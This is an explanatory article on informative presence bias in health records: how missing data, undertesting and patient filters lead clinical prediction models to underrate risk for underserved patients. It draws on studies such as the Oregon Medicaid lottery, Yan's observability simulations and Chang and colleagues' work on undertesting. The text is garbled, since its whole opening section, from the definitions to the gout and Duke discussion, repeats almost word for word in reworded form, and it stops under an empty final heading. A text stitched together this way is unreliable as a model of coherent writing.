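# Informative presence bias in health records and whom clinical AI serves

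## What does it mean for the presence of data to be informative?

An electronic health record (EHR) is a care provider's digital file of a patient's diagnoses, tests, prescriptions and visits. Providers adopted EHRs mainly for billing, scheduling and clinical notes. Researchers have since used them to build clinical prediction models, which are formulas or trained models that estimate a patient's risk of some outcome from recorded data. A hospital might use one to choose patients for extra nursing, or to warn staff that a patient on a ward is getting worse.

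The presence of data is informative when we can learn something about a patient just from whether a value was recorded. A health record exists because someone got care, and its contents depend on how ill the person was and on whether they had insurance, a doctor and a way of getting to the clinic. Informative presence bias is the error that results when an analyst or a model treats the record as if it reflected only the patient's health. A model can then mistake people who got no care for people who needed none, and direct help to patients who already had it.

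### How an entry gets into the record

Before a laboratory value can appear in a health record, somebody has to feel unwell, or remember a check-up, and decide to seek care. Then they have to reach it, and *Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) lists money, transport and distance among the factors that determine whether they do. Staff register the patient, which adds an address and billing details to the record. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* (Gianfrancesco and Goldstein, 2021) notes that health details are added only at the clinical visit.

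A test result enters the record only if a clinician thinks the test is worth ordering. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) give the example of a patient with a raised white blood cell count, a common sign of infection, which nobody will know about unless a physician asks for the test. They add that somebody also has to choose a code for each diagnosis, and reimbursement rules may influence the choice. The date on a diabetes code is the day the physician made the diagnosis, and the disease may have begun much earlier.

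A patient's record can change while their health stays the same. In one study that Agniel and colleagues cite, payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses.

### Illness and access

Sick patients get more tests. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues measured how many more in *Hidden in plain sight* (2014). To avoid judging illness by how much was in the chart, they used the class that anaesthetists give each patient, which in their sample ran from 1 (a normal healthy person) to 4 (severe disease that constantly threatens life). Among 10,000 people who had anaesthesia at three New York hospitals, those in class 4 had laboratory results on about five times as many days in the preceding year as those in class 1, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many, after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis and procedure. The class is not perfectly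 independent of the chart, because anaesthetists read the chart too, but they also examine the patient and talk to the family.

But patients can have many records without being sick. In the same sample, patients in the pregnancy and childbirth category had laboratory results on an average of 6.3 days, compared with 5.2 for diseases of the circulatory system and 3.3 for tumours. Pregnant patients have scheduled visits whether or not anything is wrong.

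Access to care also affects how much data a record contains. In 2008 Oregon ran what became a randomized experiment when it expanded Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, by drawing names from a waiting list. *The Oregon experiment* (2013) reports data collected about two years later from 6,387 adults whom the lottery had selected and 5,842 whom it had not. Because chance decided who could apply, the researchers could attribute later differences to coverage. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's results page, *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, coverage added 2.7 office visits a year to a base of 5.5 and raised the probability of a new diabetes diagnosis by 3.8 percentage points from a base of 1.1 percent. Yet the researchers' blood tests showed no significant effect on average glycated hemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over the past few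 months, or on the share of people with a level of 6.5 percent or above.

Insurance coverage raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by 3.8 percentage points but lowered the probability of screening positive for depression by about 9 points. Counting only diagnoses would have made the insured group look more depressed. Participants reported these diagnoses themselves, so the figures do not come from medical charts. Coverage had no significant effect on diagnoses of high blood pressure or high cholesterol, so access does not add every kind of data at the same rate.

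If illness alone determined what was recorded, an empty record would suggest that nobody tested the person because nothing seemed wrong. If access to care alone determined it, an empty record would not be reassuring, and might point to illness that nobody had found or treated. The first reading lowers the estimate of risk and the second raises it, but the empty record alone doesn't show which is correct. *Area-Level Social Vulnerability and Severe COVID-19*, a study of health systems in southeastern Pennsylvania, had this problem. Its comparison group consisted of people with at least one visit in the previous year, and the study acknowledges that those left out may have been healthier or may have faced barriers to care.

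### Definitions, and where the term comes from

The definitions most commonly used for prediction come from *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020), a review of 36 articles on methods for handling the problem. *Informative presence* means that the presence or absence of a patient's data at a given time carries information about the patient's health. *Informative observation* extends this to repeated data, where the timing, frequency or intensity of a patient's measurements carries information about how the patient's condition is evolving. Both definitions mention only health, but they should also include access to care, since data can just as well be missing because a patient could not get an appointment.

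To illustrate informative presence, Sisk and colleagues plot the blood pressure of two patients over time, including the values that nobody measured. One patient has a single reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest. The other patient's pressure stays normal, and nobody measured it because neither the patient nor the clinician saw a need to. An analyst who has only the record and replaces the missing value with the average of the recorded ones would assign the healthy patient an alarmingly high blood pressure.

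Blood glucose in intensive care is an example of informative observation. If one patient has many more measurements than another, that patient's glucose is probably much higher and much more variable. Such differences in sampling can mislead even experts. Researchers once attributed a 24-hour pattern in the glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work, which *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* recounts, traced at least part of the pattern to more intensive sampling of the sicker patients.

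Before these definitions, Benjamin Goldstein, Matthew Phelan and colleagues at Duke University had named the idea "informed presence". *Illustrating Informed Presence Bias in Electronic Health Records Data* (Phelan, Bhavsar and Goldstein, 2017) uses the term for all the biases that arise from how patients interact with a health system, including which system they choose and whether they were referred.

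The Duke group itself is not very worried about these biases. In *How and when informative visit processes can bias inference* (2019), Goldstein, Phelan and colleagues simulated patients whose visits depended on a biomarker, and compared real EHR data with data from a randomized trial. Bias appeared only when the biomarker was strongly associated with both the outcome and the visits, and a few uninformative visits reduced it. They concluded that informative visits can exaggerate an association but cannot create one.

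Weiskopf and colleagues give an example of an association appearing between two unrelated conditions. Suppose that gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated, and that students look for a link using only the 1,427 of a hospital's 10,000 patients who attend its rheumatology clinic. Gout then seems to protect against rheumatoid arthritis, with a risk ratio of 0.11 instead of the true 1.0. This happens because clinic patients without gout must have come for some other reason, often rheumatoid arthritis. Clinic attendance is a collider, a variable with two or more causes, and selecting people by a collider creates an association between its causes. Health care use in general is also a collider, caused by both need and access.

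I think the two results are compatible because the Duke simulation varied how often people had measurements, while the clinic example concerns who gets into the data at all.

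## What does it mean for the presence of data to be informative?

An electronic health record (EHR) is a care provider's digital file of a patient's diagnoses, tests, prescriptions and visits. Providers adopted EHRs mainly for billing, scheduling and clinical notes, but researchers have since also used them to build clinical prediction models. These are formulas or trained models that estimate a patient's risk of some outcome from recorded data. A hospital might use such a model to choose patients for extra nursing, or to warn staff that someone on a ward is getting worse.

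The presence of data is informative when the fact that a value is recorded or missing reveals something about the patient. A health record exists because someone got care, and its contents depend on how ill the person is and on whether they had insurance, a doctor and a way to get to the clinic. Informative presence bias is the error that results when an analyst or a model ignores this and treats the record as a plain picture of health. A model can then treat people who got no care as if they needed none, and direct help to patients who already had it.

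### How an entry gets into the record

Before a laboratory value can appear in a health record, someone has to feel unwell or remember a check-up, decide to seek care, and then reach it. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) lists money, transport and distance among the factors that determine whether they reach it. Registration adds demographic and billing details to the record, but *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* (Gianfrancesco and Goldstein, 2021) points out that health details come only with the clinical visit.

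A test result enters the record only if a clinician thinks the test worth ordering. A patient may have a raised white blood cell count, a common sign of infection, but nobody will know unless a physician orders the test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) give this example in *Biases in electronic health record data* and add that reimbursement policies can influence which billing code is recorded. The date on a diabetes code is the day the physician made the diagnosis, though the disease may have begun much earlier.

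A patient's record can change even when their condition does not. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which financial incentives for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses.

### Illness and access

Sicker patients get more tests. To measure illness without simply counting what was in the chart, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, used the class that anaesthesia staff give each patient, which in their sample ran from 1 (a normal healthy person) to 4 (severe disease that constantly threatens life). The sample was 10,000 people who had anaesthesia at a New York medical center and two affiliated hospitals. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis and procedure, patients in class 4 had laboratory results on about five times as many days in the preceding year as those in class 1, and medication orders on nearly seven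 times as many. The measure is not fully independent of the chart, because the staff read it too, but they also assess the patient directly.

Patients can have extensive records without being sick, though. In the same sample, patients in the pregnancy and childbirth category had laboratory results on 6.3 days on average, compared with 5.2 for diseases of the circulatory system and 3.3 for tumours. Pregnancy involves scheduled visits whether or not anything is wrong.

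Access to care also adds data to health records, and a randomized experiment provides evidence of this. In 2008 Oregon expanded Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, by drawing names from a waiting list. *The Oregon experiment* (2013) reports data collected about two years later from 6,387 adults whom the lottery had selected and 5,842 whom it had not. Because chance had decided who could apply, the researchers could attribute later differences to coverage. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's results page, *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, coverage added 2.7 office visits a year to a base of 5.5 and raised the probability of a new diabetes diagnosis by 3.8 percentage points from a base of 1.1 percent. But the researchers detected no significant effect on average glycated hemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over the past few months, or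 on the share of people with a level of 6.5 percent or above.

Coverage raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by 3.8 percentage points but lowered the probability of screening positive for depression by about 9 points. Judged by diagnoses alone, the insured group would have seemed more depressed. Participants reported these diagnoses themselves, so the figures don't come from medical charts. The effect also varied by condition, with no significant change in diagnoses of high blood pressure or high cholesterol.

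An empty record doesn't show whether a person was healthy or couldn't get care. If illness were the only reason records contained data, an empty one would be good news, because it would mean nobody tested this person since nothing seemed wrong. If access to care were the only reason, an empty record would offer no reassurance and might point to illness that nobody had found or treated. The first reading lowers the estimate of risk and the second raises it. *Area-Level Social Vulnerability and Severe COVID-19*, a study of health systems in southeastern Pennsylvania, faced this problem. Its comparison group included only people with at least one visit in the previous year, and the paper acknowledges that the people excluded may have been healthier or may have faced barriers to care.

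### Definitions, and where the term comes from

The usual definitions for prediction work come from *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020), a review of 36 articles on methods for handling the problem. *Informative presence* means that the presence or absence of a patient's data at a given time carries information about the patient's health. *Informative observation* means that the timing, frequency or intensity of a patient's measurements carries information about how the patient's condition is evolving. Both definitions mention only health, but they should also include access to care, since data can be missing because a patient could not get an appointment.

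To illustrate informative presence, Sisk and colleagues draw the blood pressure of two patients over time, including the values that nobody measured. One patient has a single reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest. The other's pressure stays normal throughout, and there is no reading because either the patient or the clinician saw no need to check. An analyst who has only the record and fills in the missing value with the average of the recorded ones would give the healthy patient an alarming number too.

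Their example of informative observation is blood glucose in intensive care. One patient's glucose is measured much more often than another's, probably because it is much higher and more variable. Such patterns can mislead specialists, as when researchers at first attributed a 24-hour variation in the glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how later work traced at least part of the variation to more intensive sampling of the sicker patients.

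Before these definitions appeared, Benjamin Goldstein, Matthew Phelan and colleagues at Duke University had already named the idea "informed presence". *Illustrating Informed Presence Bias in Electronic Health Records Data* (Phelan, Bhavsar and Goldstein, 2017) applies the name to all the biases that arise from how patients interact with a health system, including which system they choose and whether they were referred.

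The Duke group is fairly unconcerned about these biases. In *How and when informative visit processes can bias inference*, Goldstein, Phelan and colleagues (2019) simulated visits that depended on a biomarker, and also compared real EHR data with data from a randomized trial. Bias appeared only when the biomarker was strongly associated with both the outcome and the visits, and the presence of some uninformative visits reduced it. They concluded that informative visits can exaggerate an association but cannot create one.

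Weiskopf and colleagues give an example in which selecting patients creates a false association. In the example, gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated, and students look for a link using only the 1,427 patients of a rheumatology clinic, out of 10,000 charts. Among these patients, gout seems to protect against arthritis, with a risk ratio of 0.11 instead of the true value of 1.0. This happens because a clinic patient without gout must have had some other reason to come, and that reason is often arthritis. Epidemiologists call clinic attendance a collider, a variable that two or more others cause. Selecting people by a collider creates an association between its causes. Use of health care in general is also a collider, caused by need and access.

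The two results are compatible. The Duke simulation varied how measurements accumulated over time, while the clinic example concerns who appears in the data at all, so the simulation's reassuring result does not apply to people who never enter the data.

### What the timing of a test gives away

Agniel and colleagues studied 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals over one year, 2005 to 2006, to find which features of 272 common laboratory tests predicted survival three years later. With age, sex and race held constant, the presence of a test order was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were less likely to survive, as one would expect if doctors test the sick. For the other 22, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen tests, which the two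 hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. People who get check-ups have a doctor and see them while feeling well, and the study cannot separate the role of access to care from that of good health or careful habits.

They then compared the test result with the circumstances of the order (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the last test of the same kind) as predictors. For 174 tests, at least one of the two improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. The circumstances predicted better than the result in 118 of those, or 68 percent.

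The white blood cell count is one example. Of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4 percent survived. At 4 p.m., 93.0 percent of patients with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4 percent of those with an abnormally high count. Doctors mostly see sick patients in the middle of the night, so the time of the test is associated with survival even though the time itself does no harm. The order is a record of the doctor's judgement, which usually appears nowhere else in the file.

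The models were deliberately simple, each using one kind of test, and the difference between inpatients and outpatients explains some of the effect of the hour. Agniel and colleagues also warn that such a survival model might only be useful at the two hospitals they studied. Better models have not removed the problem, however. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model trained on sequences of 39 laboratory measures. It lists the more frequent testing of sicker patients as a source of bias, and notes that the pattern of missing tests may itself encode clinical context.

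### Missing at random, and missing not at random

Statisticians have long had a vocabulary for missing data. Let *X* be a patient's blood pressure, let *Z* be everything else in the record, such as age, and let *R* equal 1 if somebody recorded *X* and 0 otherwise.

Data are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) when the chance that a value is recorded does not depend on anything about the patient, so that P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Z*) = P(*R* = 1). *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* gives the example of a dropped test tube.

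Data are *missing at random* (MAR) when the chance that a value is recorded may vary between patients but the observed data explain all of the variation, that is, P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Z*) = P(*R* = 1 | *Z*). The term is often misunderstood. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains it with simulated data in which blood pressure is missing for 80 percent of young people without cardiovascular disease and only 10 percent of elderly people with it. The missing pressures are therefore lower on average than the recorded ones. Among people of the same age and disease status, though, missing and recorded pressures are similar, so knowing that a young man's pressure is missing tells us nothing more about it than his age and disease status already do.

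Data are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when the chance that *X* is missing still depends on *X* after accounting for *Z*. Bhaskaran and Smeeth imagine patients with the same age and recorded history, some of whom are overweight. The clinician sees who is overweight and weighs those patients, so the missing values of body mass index tend to be low. People with high blood pressure, by contrast, may miss appointments because of headaches, in which case the missing blood pressure values tend to be high.

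Sisk and colleagues say that informative presence implies a missing-not-at-random (MNAR) process, but they distinguish it from ordinary missingness because nobody intended to collect the value at that visit. Values missing because of poor access to care are especially likely to be MNAR, since the record often lacks the facts that would explain their absence, such as income and education. No test on the recorded data can determine whether values are MNAR, because it would need the missing values.

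### Three kinds of absence

People who have never used a provider have no row in its data, so counting missing values there will not reveal them. They may have a full record elsewhere.

Others have a record with a *known gap*, such as a blood pressure or cholesterol value that nobody measured. In the anaesthesia sample of Rusanov and colleagues, 25.2 percent of patients had no laboratory results for the year. An analyst can at least see such a gap and decide how to handle it.

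A *silent gap* is missing data that looks like an answer. Data sets usually represent a diagnosis as yes or no, and a patient without the code gets a "no" whether a doctor ruled the disease out or nobody looked. Gianfrancesco and Goldstein describe diagnosis codes as having low sensitivity and high specificity, meaning that a code is good evidence of disease but its absence is much weaker evidence of health. The extra diabetes diagnoses in Oregon give an idea of the scale, since most of those people would presumably still have been recorded as "no" without coverage.

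Silent gaps matter because of how people build and grade prediction models. A model takes *inputs*, such as age, test results and past visits, and learns to predict a *label*, the outcome its developers chose. The label can be recorded, meaning it comes from the health record, or measured, meaning it comes from a test given to everyone. The model usually returns a risk, and its users set a *cutoff* above which it flags a patient.

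Three measures of performance recur in this literature. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. The *AUC* (or AUROC) is the probability that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is chance. It depends only on how the model orders patients, so it needs no cutoff. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risk matches the observed rate of the label.

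Measures of a model's performance depend on which label one uses. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have diabetes and doctors have diagnosed 70 of them. A model flags 56 of the diagnosed patients and 6 of the other 30. Its sensitivity is 80 percent when measured against recorded diagnoses and 62 percent when measured against a blood test given to everyone. If its predicted risks average 7 percent, they match the recorded rate but are three percentage points below the true rate.

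## How does unequal access to care turn into a lower predicted risk?

In the diabetes example above, predicted risks averaged 7 percent when the true rate was 10 percent, because doctors had not diagnosed every case. If doctors miss the same share of cases in every group, the predictions are too low for everyone, but the model may still pick out roughly the right people. It is more likely to pick out the wrong people when doctors miss a larger share of cases in one group than in another.

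Poor access to care can lower a person's predicted risk by causing missed diagnoses. Developers may also leave the person out of the training data for having too few visits, or the record may contain too little for the model to distinguish a sick person from a healthy one.

### Who gets into the training data

Developers often drop patients with sparse records before training a model, which is reasonable because the gaps are ambiguous. A patient who came to a hospital once in ten years may have been well the rest of the time, or may have gone to a different hospital. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) point out in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* that data from a single site can miss critical events because patients also get care elsewhere.

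The filters can remove many patients. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, describe Comet, a family of models that predict a patient's next medical events from earlier ones. They started with Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patients whose health systems use Epic software, and kept 118 million. Patients had to be at least 18 at the start of 2012 and have had two face-to-face encounters within two years at some point between then and April 2025. The age rule accounts for some of the loss. The encounter rule was meant to remove people who get their primary care outside the participating health systems, but it also removes an adult who made one emergency visit and could not afford to come back.

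Comet has special inputs for the passage of time, which let it learn from gaps in a record. But its developers tested it on a random tenth of the same filtered patients, so the results cannot show how it performs on the people they filtered out. They also did not check its performance within subgroups.

Requiring a minimum number of visits also changes how common diseases appear to be. In *Denominators Matter*, Cocoros, Ochoa and colleagues (2019) counted chronic conditions among adults at three groups of medical practices in Massachusetts. Among the 1.25 million adults with at least one visit in two years, 10.4 percent had asthma and 24.1 percent were obese. Among the 868,000 with at least two visits in one year, the figures were 13.0 and 28.5 percent, even after adjustment for age, sex and race. Smoking stayed at about 15.5 percent. Patients counted as asthmatic only if they had two diagnosis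 codes or two prescriptions, so frequent visitors had more chances to qualify, which may explain some of the increase. The rest fits Rusanov and colleagues' warning that requiring sufficient data selects sicker patients. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* comes to the same conclusion.

A filter that selects sicker patients can lower the predicted risk of people who don't get care, even though it raises the average risk in the training data. Among people who see a doctor several times a year, the absence of a diabetes code usually means that they don't have diabetes. A model trained only on them learns to associate a missing code with lower risk, and it makes the same association for people whom no doctor has examined.

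Filters can also remove a larger share of some racial groups than of others. Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, applied 19 common filters, one at a time, to four data sets covering about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a medical center in Los Angeles, requiring at least one diagnosis kept 41 percent of patients, and requiring six years of observation kept 18 percent. At the same center, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. The differences between groups were much smaller in All of Us, an American research program that recruits heavily from underrepresented populations.

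These comparisons are limited because race was unknown for 36 percent of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 60 percent at Columbia University's medical center, and this group had the greatest losses. With samples this big, even a small difference is statistically significant. The researchers also trained no models, so they could not say how much including the lost patients would have changed predictions.

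Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, applied eleven filters to the vital signs of intensive-care patients and trained models to predict death in hospital and stays of more than three days. Some filters removed only impossible readings, such as a heart rate of 9,999,999 beats a minute. Others removed whole patients, such as anyone with a ten-hour gap in a single vital sign. The researchers think such gaps often come from severe illness, transfers and procedures. If so, the filter removes many of the hardest cases.

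The study's account of how filtering affects accuracy is inconsistent. In one passage, the filters that remove whole patients make predictions of death much worse. In another, the filter on sparse records makes them better by separating survivors more sharply from those who died. Two studies that filter the same data differently may involve prediction tasks of different difficulty. Everyone in the data was already in intensive care, so the study doesn't measure the effect of access to care.

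### What the model has to go on

A person who gets past the filters may still have very little in the record. Suppose two women both have high blood pressure and high blood glucose, but only one has a regular doctor, who has recorded both. A model predicts diabetes by adding up log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). It starts everyone at −3, adds 1 for a blood pressure diagnosis and adds 1.2 for a high glucose result. The woman with a doctor gets −0.8, a risk of 31 percent. The other woman has neither condition recorded, so she stays at −3, a risk of 5 percent.

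The 5 percent may be correct on average for people with empty records, since most of them may be healthy, but it is far too low for her. Better labels would not help, because the model has no input that distinguishes her from the healthy ones.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, tested what happens when a model moves between full and thin records. They used data from a network of health systems, mostly in Florida, that had linked its records to claims from Medicaid and Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. The claims cover visits to any provider. For each patient, the researchers calculated the share of outpatient visits in the claims that also appeared in the health records, did the same for hospital stays, and averaged the two shares. They called continuity high when the average was at least 20 percent.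 Even with this low threshold, only about a quarter of the patients with type 2 diabetes had high continuity under the study's broadest definition of the disease.

The researchers then trained models to predict a diabetes diagnosis. With the broadest definition, the AUCs were:

| Training data | Tested on high continuity | Tested on low continuity |
|---|---|---|
| High continuity only | 0.901 | 0.569 |
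| Low continuity only | 0.600 | 0.795 |
| Both | 0.860 | 0.788 |

The model trained on the fuller records did little better than chance on the thin ones. Lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on thin records reached 0.795 on the same kind of patient. Much of the loss came from the mismatch between the two kinds of record. Training on all patients removed most of the loss but lowered performance by 0.041 for those with fuller records.

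The figures need some caution because Huang and colleagues matched each diabetes patient with one person who had no diabetes code. The AUCs may therefore not carry over to an ordinary clinic population, and people with undiagnosed diabetes counted as healthy. The preprint also still has "xx" in place of the study dates.

In this study, high continuity was more common among Black patients (about 35 percent) and Hispanic patients (39 percent) than among White patients (about 20 percent). Huang and colleagues suggest that the linked Medicaid claims may explain the difference. Keeping only high-continuity patients in this network would have removed White patients at the highest rate of the three groups. The model trained on all patients also had a higher false alarm rate for Black patients (19 percent) and Hispanic patients (17 percent) than for White patients (7 percent). Minority patients therefore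 do not always have thinner records or get lower scores.

### What counts as the outcome

A model can learn the wrong risks if its labels are wrong, even when it has plenty of information about everyone. For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 200 true cases of a disease. The record captures 80 percent of the cases in the well-served group and 50 percent in the underserved group, and everyone without a recorded diagnosis is labeled healthy.

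| | Well-served group | Underserved group |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded cases | 160 | 100 |
| Risk the model learns | 16% | 10% |
| True risk | 20% | 20% |
| Above a cutoff of 12% | Yes | No |

If a hospital offered extra care to everyone with a predicted risk above 12 percent, the whole well-served group would qualify and nobody in the underserved group would, although the two groups are equally ill.

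A calibration check would show no error, because the model's predictions exactly match the rates of recorded diagnosis, both in each group and overall. Where the model predicts 16 percent, 160 people in 1,000 have a recorded diagnosis, and where it predicts 10 percent, 100 in 1,000 do.

If every recorded diagnosis is correct, the general rule is

recorded risk = true risk × probability that the record captures a true case.

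A cutoff of 12 percent recorded risk therefore corresponds to a true risk of 15 percent in the well-served group (0.12 / 0.8) and 24 percent in the underserved group (0.12 / 0.5). People in the underserved group have to be considerably sicker to get the same help.

This happens only if the model can distinguish the groups, either from an input that records the group or from a correlated one, such as postcode or the number of past visits. If it can't, it predicts the average recorded risk of 13 percent for everyone, and the hospital admits both groups. That prediction is still too low, but by the same amount for everyone.

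### Outcomes that the record does not show

The 80 and 50 percent in the example are what Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, calls observability. Her dissertation comes from the Duke group that named informed presence, and defines observability as

P(*S* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *Z* = *z*),

where *Y* is the true outcome, *S* is the outcome in the data and *Z* is the data source. It is the probability that an event appears in the data, given that it happened. When this probability varies between groups, Yan speaks of differential observability.

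She simulated the problem in two stages. A first equation decides who has the outcome:

logit P(*Y* = 1) = β₀ + β₁*X*₁ + βₛ*X*ₛ

A second decides whether the record shows it:

logit P(*S* = 1 | *Y* = 1) = γ₀ + γₛ*X*ₛ

Logit means the log-odds, *X*₁ is an ordinary risk factor and *X*ₛ is the patient's group. The group can affect the illness (through βₛ), whether it is recorded (through γₛ), or both. For each setting, Yan generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 patients and trained two models on the recorded outcomes, one with the group as an input and one without. Because she had written the equations, she could compare each model's predictions with the true risks. She measured differential bias as the average shortfall in one group minus the average shortfall in the other. In the example with 2,000 people, that is 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points if the group is an input and 7 − 7 = 0 if it isn't.

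In one simulation, group membership affected only whether outcomes were recorded. The record included nearly every outcome in one group and about 27 percent in the other. A model without the group variable underestimated risk about equally for both groups. Adding the variable made the model almost perfectly calibrated to the true risk in the well-recorded group, but its predictions were too low in the other. When group membership affected only the illness, leaving the variable out created the bias, so the advice was to include it.

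Many real cases presumably involve both effects. In Yan's simulations, a variable that raised the true risk and lowered the chance of recording was generally better left out, and one that moved both in the same direction was better included. Some bias remained either way.

A developer can't tell from the record which case applies. In the simulation where the group affected only recording, Yan also compared predictions with recorded outcomes, as a developer would. The difference between the groups in calibration was 0.366 without the group variable and 0.002 with it, so the model with more bias looked better. The difference in AUC was 0.152 for both models. Including the variable will always look better in a test against recorded data, because the group is associated with the recorded outcome whatever the reason.

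Yan's real example is readmission to hospital within 30 days. A patient who goes back to a different hospital counts as not readmitted, because the first hospital has no record of the second stay. Using one hospital's discharges from 2018 and 2019, she predicted readmission from age, length of stay, source of admission and five other illnesses. Adding whether the patient lived in the hospital's county barely changed the AUCs but reduced the calibration gap between local and non-local patients from 0.018 to 0.010, which looks like an improvement.

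Yan argues that living far away probably affects only where people are readmitted, not whether they are. This is an assumption, because distance could also affect whether they are readmitted, for instance by making follow-up visits harder to get to. The hospital's own data can't test this, but data that include care at other hospitals could. Elsewhere in her dissertation, Yan uses insurance claims to estimate observability.

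### Tests that nobody ordered

Readmissions go missing from the data when they happen elsewhere, and a diagnosis can be missing because no clinician ordered the test. Many models take their label from test results and count untested patients as negative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) traces this practice through models for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and for infections caught in hospital. Developers do this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction who get tested.

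Chang and colleagues describe the situation with five variables:

- *A* is the patient's group.
- *X* is what the record holds about the patient.
- *T* is whether the patient had the test.
- *Y* is whether the patient truly has the condition.
- *Ỹ* is the label that the model sees.

Clinicians decide whether to order the test based on both *X* and *A*. If they order it, *Ỹ* equals *Y*, assuming tests are accurate. If they don't, *Ỹ* is 0 regardless of *Y*.

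*Disparate censorship* means that two groups have different testing rates, P(*T* = 1 | *A* = 0) ≠ P(*T* = 1 | *A* = 1). *Undertesting* means that one group is tested less often than the other at the same level of risk. Formally, group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if the positive part of P₀(*T* = 1 | *r*) − P₁(*T* = 1 | *r*), added up over all levels of risk *r*, is greater than zero.

Suppose one group has twice as much heart disease as another. If it also gets twice as many heart tests, neither group is necessarily undertested. If both groups are tested at the same rate, the group with more disease probably is undertested. An audit that only compares testing rates would flag a hospital with the first pattern and miss one with the second.

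Chang and colleagues then ask when undertesting makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in the other. They compare the AUCs within each group and the two cross-group AUCs, each of which is the probability that the model ranks a sick patient from one group above a healthy patient from the other. The answer depends on how the groups differ.

If the groups have the same distribution of *X* and the same risk at each value of *X*, no gap appears, even if one group is undertested. *X* doesn't distinguish the groups, so the missed cases lower both groups' scores equally, as in the version of the earlier example where everyone gets 13 percent. Chang and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because *X* reflects things like income and access to care.

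If the groups differ in *X* but have the same risk at each value of *X*, undertesting causes a gap when it affects the higher-risk group, because that group has most of the cases and so most of the labels that undertesting can remove. Undertesting the lower-risk group does little harm to the ranking.

If the same *X* means a different risk in each group, whether the model ranks patients correctly depends on how clinicians choose whom to test. Heart attacks, for example, can present differently in women and men. If clinicians weigh a woman's symptoms correctly but require a higher risk before they order a test, the sickest women still get tested first, and their ranking by risk is preserved. If clinicians instead look for the symptoms typical of men, they will miss women who are very ill, and the model will learn the wrong ranking.

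The simulation results match the theory. Chang and colleagues gave each simulated patient ten characteristics and a risk score, and defined patients as ill if they scored 5 or more. They then raised the score one group needed to get tested from 5 to 7 in steps. When they did this to the higher-risk group, both gaps grew with every step. When they did it to the lower-risk group, the gap in AUC never exceeded 0.01, even as the share of that group's cases that went undetected approached 100 percent. In the third situation, the gaps grew as the researchers made the two groups' patterns of illness more different.

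The proofs rest on strong assumptions, such as fixed thresholds for testing and illness that *X* predicts perfectly, and Chang and colleagues say it is unclear how far these hold in practice. Their measures also assess only how a model ranks patients by risk. A model can rank every patient correctly and still underestimate their risks, which matters to a hospital that uses a fixed cutoff.

One study compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database from a Boston hospital. Black patients were significantly less likely to get blood counts, basic metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays, arterial blood gas tests and BNP tests for heart failure. This shows disparate censorship, but it doesn't prove undertesting, because the comparison did not account for how ill the patients were.

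### When the score affects the next test

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's predictions can influence who gets tested. Chang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop: a group gets fewer tests, the model learns to predict low risk for that group, clinicians who follow the model order fewer tests for it, and the next model is trained on the resulting records. They did not simulate the loop or observe it in a hospital.

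In the example with 2,000 people, suppose that the hospital's extra care includes testing, which finds half of the 40 unrecorded cases in the well-served group. The underserved group gets no extra care, so its 100 unrecorded cases stay unrecorded. When the hospital retrains the model, the model learns a risk of 18 percent for the well-served group and 10 percent for the underserved group. The gap has grown from six points to eight, although the two groups were equally ill from the start.

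## How much do records miss, and do models find fewer sick people as a result?

In the example with 2,000 people, the record captured 80 percent of the cases in one group and 50 percent in the other, but those figures were invented. To measure the real ones, researchers need a second source of information about the same patients that doesn't depend on what their doctors wrote down. One recent study compared American health records with patients' survey answers, and another compared British records with blood tests that a research project gave to all its participants.

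### Diagnoses that patients report and records lack

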